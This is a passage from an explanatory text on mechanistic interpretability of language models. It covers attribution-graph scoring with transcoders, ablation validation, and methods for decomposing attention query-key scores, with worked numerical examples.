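Suppose a logit receives 6 from feature F and −2 from an error node. F receives 3 from feature E and −1 from another error node, and E receives all its input from the embeddings. Shares are calculated from absolute values, so F supplies 6/8, or 75 percent, of the logit's input, and E supplies 3/4, or 75 percent, of F's. E's influence on the logit is therefore 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent. The error nodes would have the same shares if their contributions were positive.

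*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives plain definitions of two scores for such a graph. The replacement score is the fraction of the paths from embeddings to logits that run entirely through features, weighted by strength. In the example it is 56 percent. The completeness score is the fraction of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or embeddings, with each node weighted by its influence on the logit. The fractions for the logit, F and E are 75, 75 and 100 percent, and their weights are 1, 0.75 and 0.56, so the score is 81 percent. (This isn't completeness in the sense of the axiom, which the graph satisfies automatically because error nodes supply whatever is missing.)

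On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A version with a separate transcoder for each layer had nearly the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Paths in the per-layer version are longer, so each is more likely to pass through an error node.

Even a graph with few errors is too large to read, so the researchers normally keep only the nodes that account for 80 percent of the influence. For one made-up acronym, this left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, with the deleted nodes counted as errors. Keeping 95 percent of the influence left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

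To test the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts. A feature's total influence on the logit predicted the change in the model's output better than its direct edge did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation. This is the clearest evidence here that tracing credit backward adds information beyond direct contributions. Influence between pairs of features also matched the effects of ablation fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Neither test accounts for sign, so they can't show whether the graph correctly distinguishes support from suppression.

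The experiments also held attention weights at their original values, so they couldn't reveal errors caused by freezing attention. In another test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably in later layers. To change the model's answer, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values instead of zero, which suggests that the features captured only part of the mechanism.

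Attribution graphs don't require a transcoder. *ADAG* (2026) builds them from the model's own MLP neurons, using relevance propagation to calculate the credit.

### What does fixing attention hide?

A frozen attention weight shows that a head moved information from one token to another, but not why it read that token. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Their graph traced the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but didn't show that the model attended to that token because it came after "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the B in the list of options, but didn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

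The Mary and John task has the same problem. The second "John" matters largely because it changes where the name movers attend. A method that passes credit only through values can trace "Mary" back to the earlier "Mary", but it misses this effect of the second "John". Blocking credit through the attention weights also seems to hurt the ranking of tokens on ordinary text. In the test by Chen and colleagues, CP-LRP scored 0.049, compared with 0.066 for AttnLRP.

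Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs by splitting the attention scores themselves. Let aᵢ be the parts of the residual stream at the position doing the reading, bⱼ the parts at the position it reads, and W the product of the head's query and key matrices. Leaving out constant factors, the score is:

score = (Σ aᵢ)ᵀ W (Σ bⱼ) = Σ aᵢᵀ W bⱼ

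The last sum has one term for every pair of parts, and each term is that pair's contribution to the score. In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copied "Sally" had high scores partly because features for the name of an aunt or uncle were active at both positions. Other pairs raised the same heads' scores for names in general.

When the researchers removed that feature from the keys of the important heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to change roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, probably because the other heads had been compensating, as in self-repair. On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features that mark a correct answer. Moving those features to another option changed the model's choice.

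A hundred parts at each position produce 10,000 pairs, so later work has tried to reduce the number that matter. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for a few directions that earlier components write to and a head reads from. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model to attend to fewer tokens. Its sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than GPT-2 to account for 90 percent of an edge in an attribution graph.

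Splitting the scores still doesn't fully explain the weights, because softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at every position. A head may attend to "Sally" mainly because every other token scored low. Kamath and colleagues can examine the scores at the other positions, but they have no automatic way to find which ones mattered. Their method also replaces transcoder features with features of the residual stream, so credit no longer passes linearly through the MLPs.

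*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of an attention score its explanation leaves out. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B lists of items in labelled boxes and asked which box held a certain item. They split each attention score into a part for the item's place in the list, a part for its identity, and an unexplained remainder. Swapping both explained parts between two boxes moved most of the attention from one box to the other, while swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. Where the two explained parts overlap, the researchers credit the overlap to whichever part they subtract first.

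A change in an attention score raises the same problem when both the query and the key have changed. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines how models report a concept that researchers have injected into their activations. It splits the resulting change in attention into two terms:

change in score = (change in key) × (new query) + (old key) × (change in query)

Removing the key term altered the attention weights 3 to 7 times as much as removing the query term. Part of this gap may come from the formula, which gives more credit to the key than to the query. If the query and key both rise from 1 to 2, the score rises from 1 to 4, and the formula assigns 2 of the extra 3 units to the key and 1 to the query. Weighting the key's change by the old query and the query's change by the new key would reverse this split. A separate term for the joint effect would show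 how much of the gap the formula causes.
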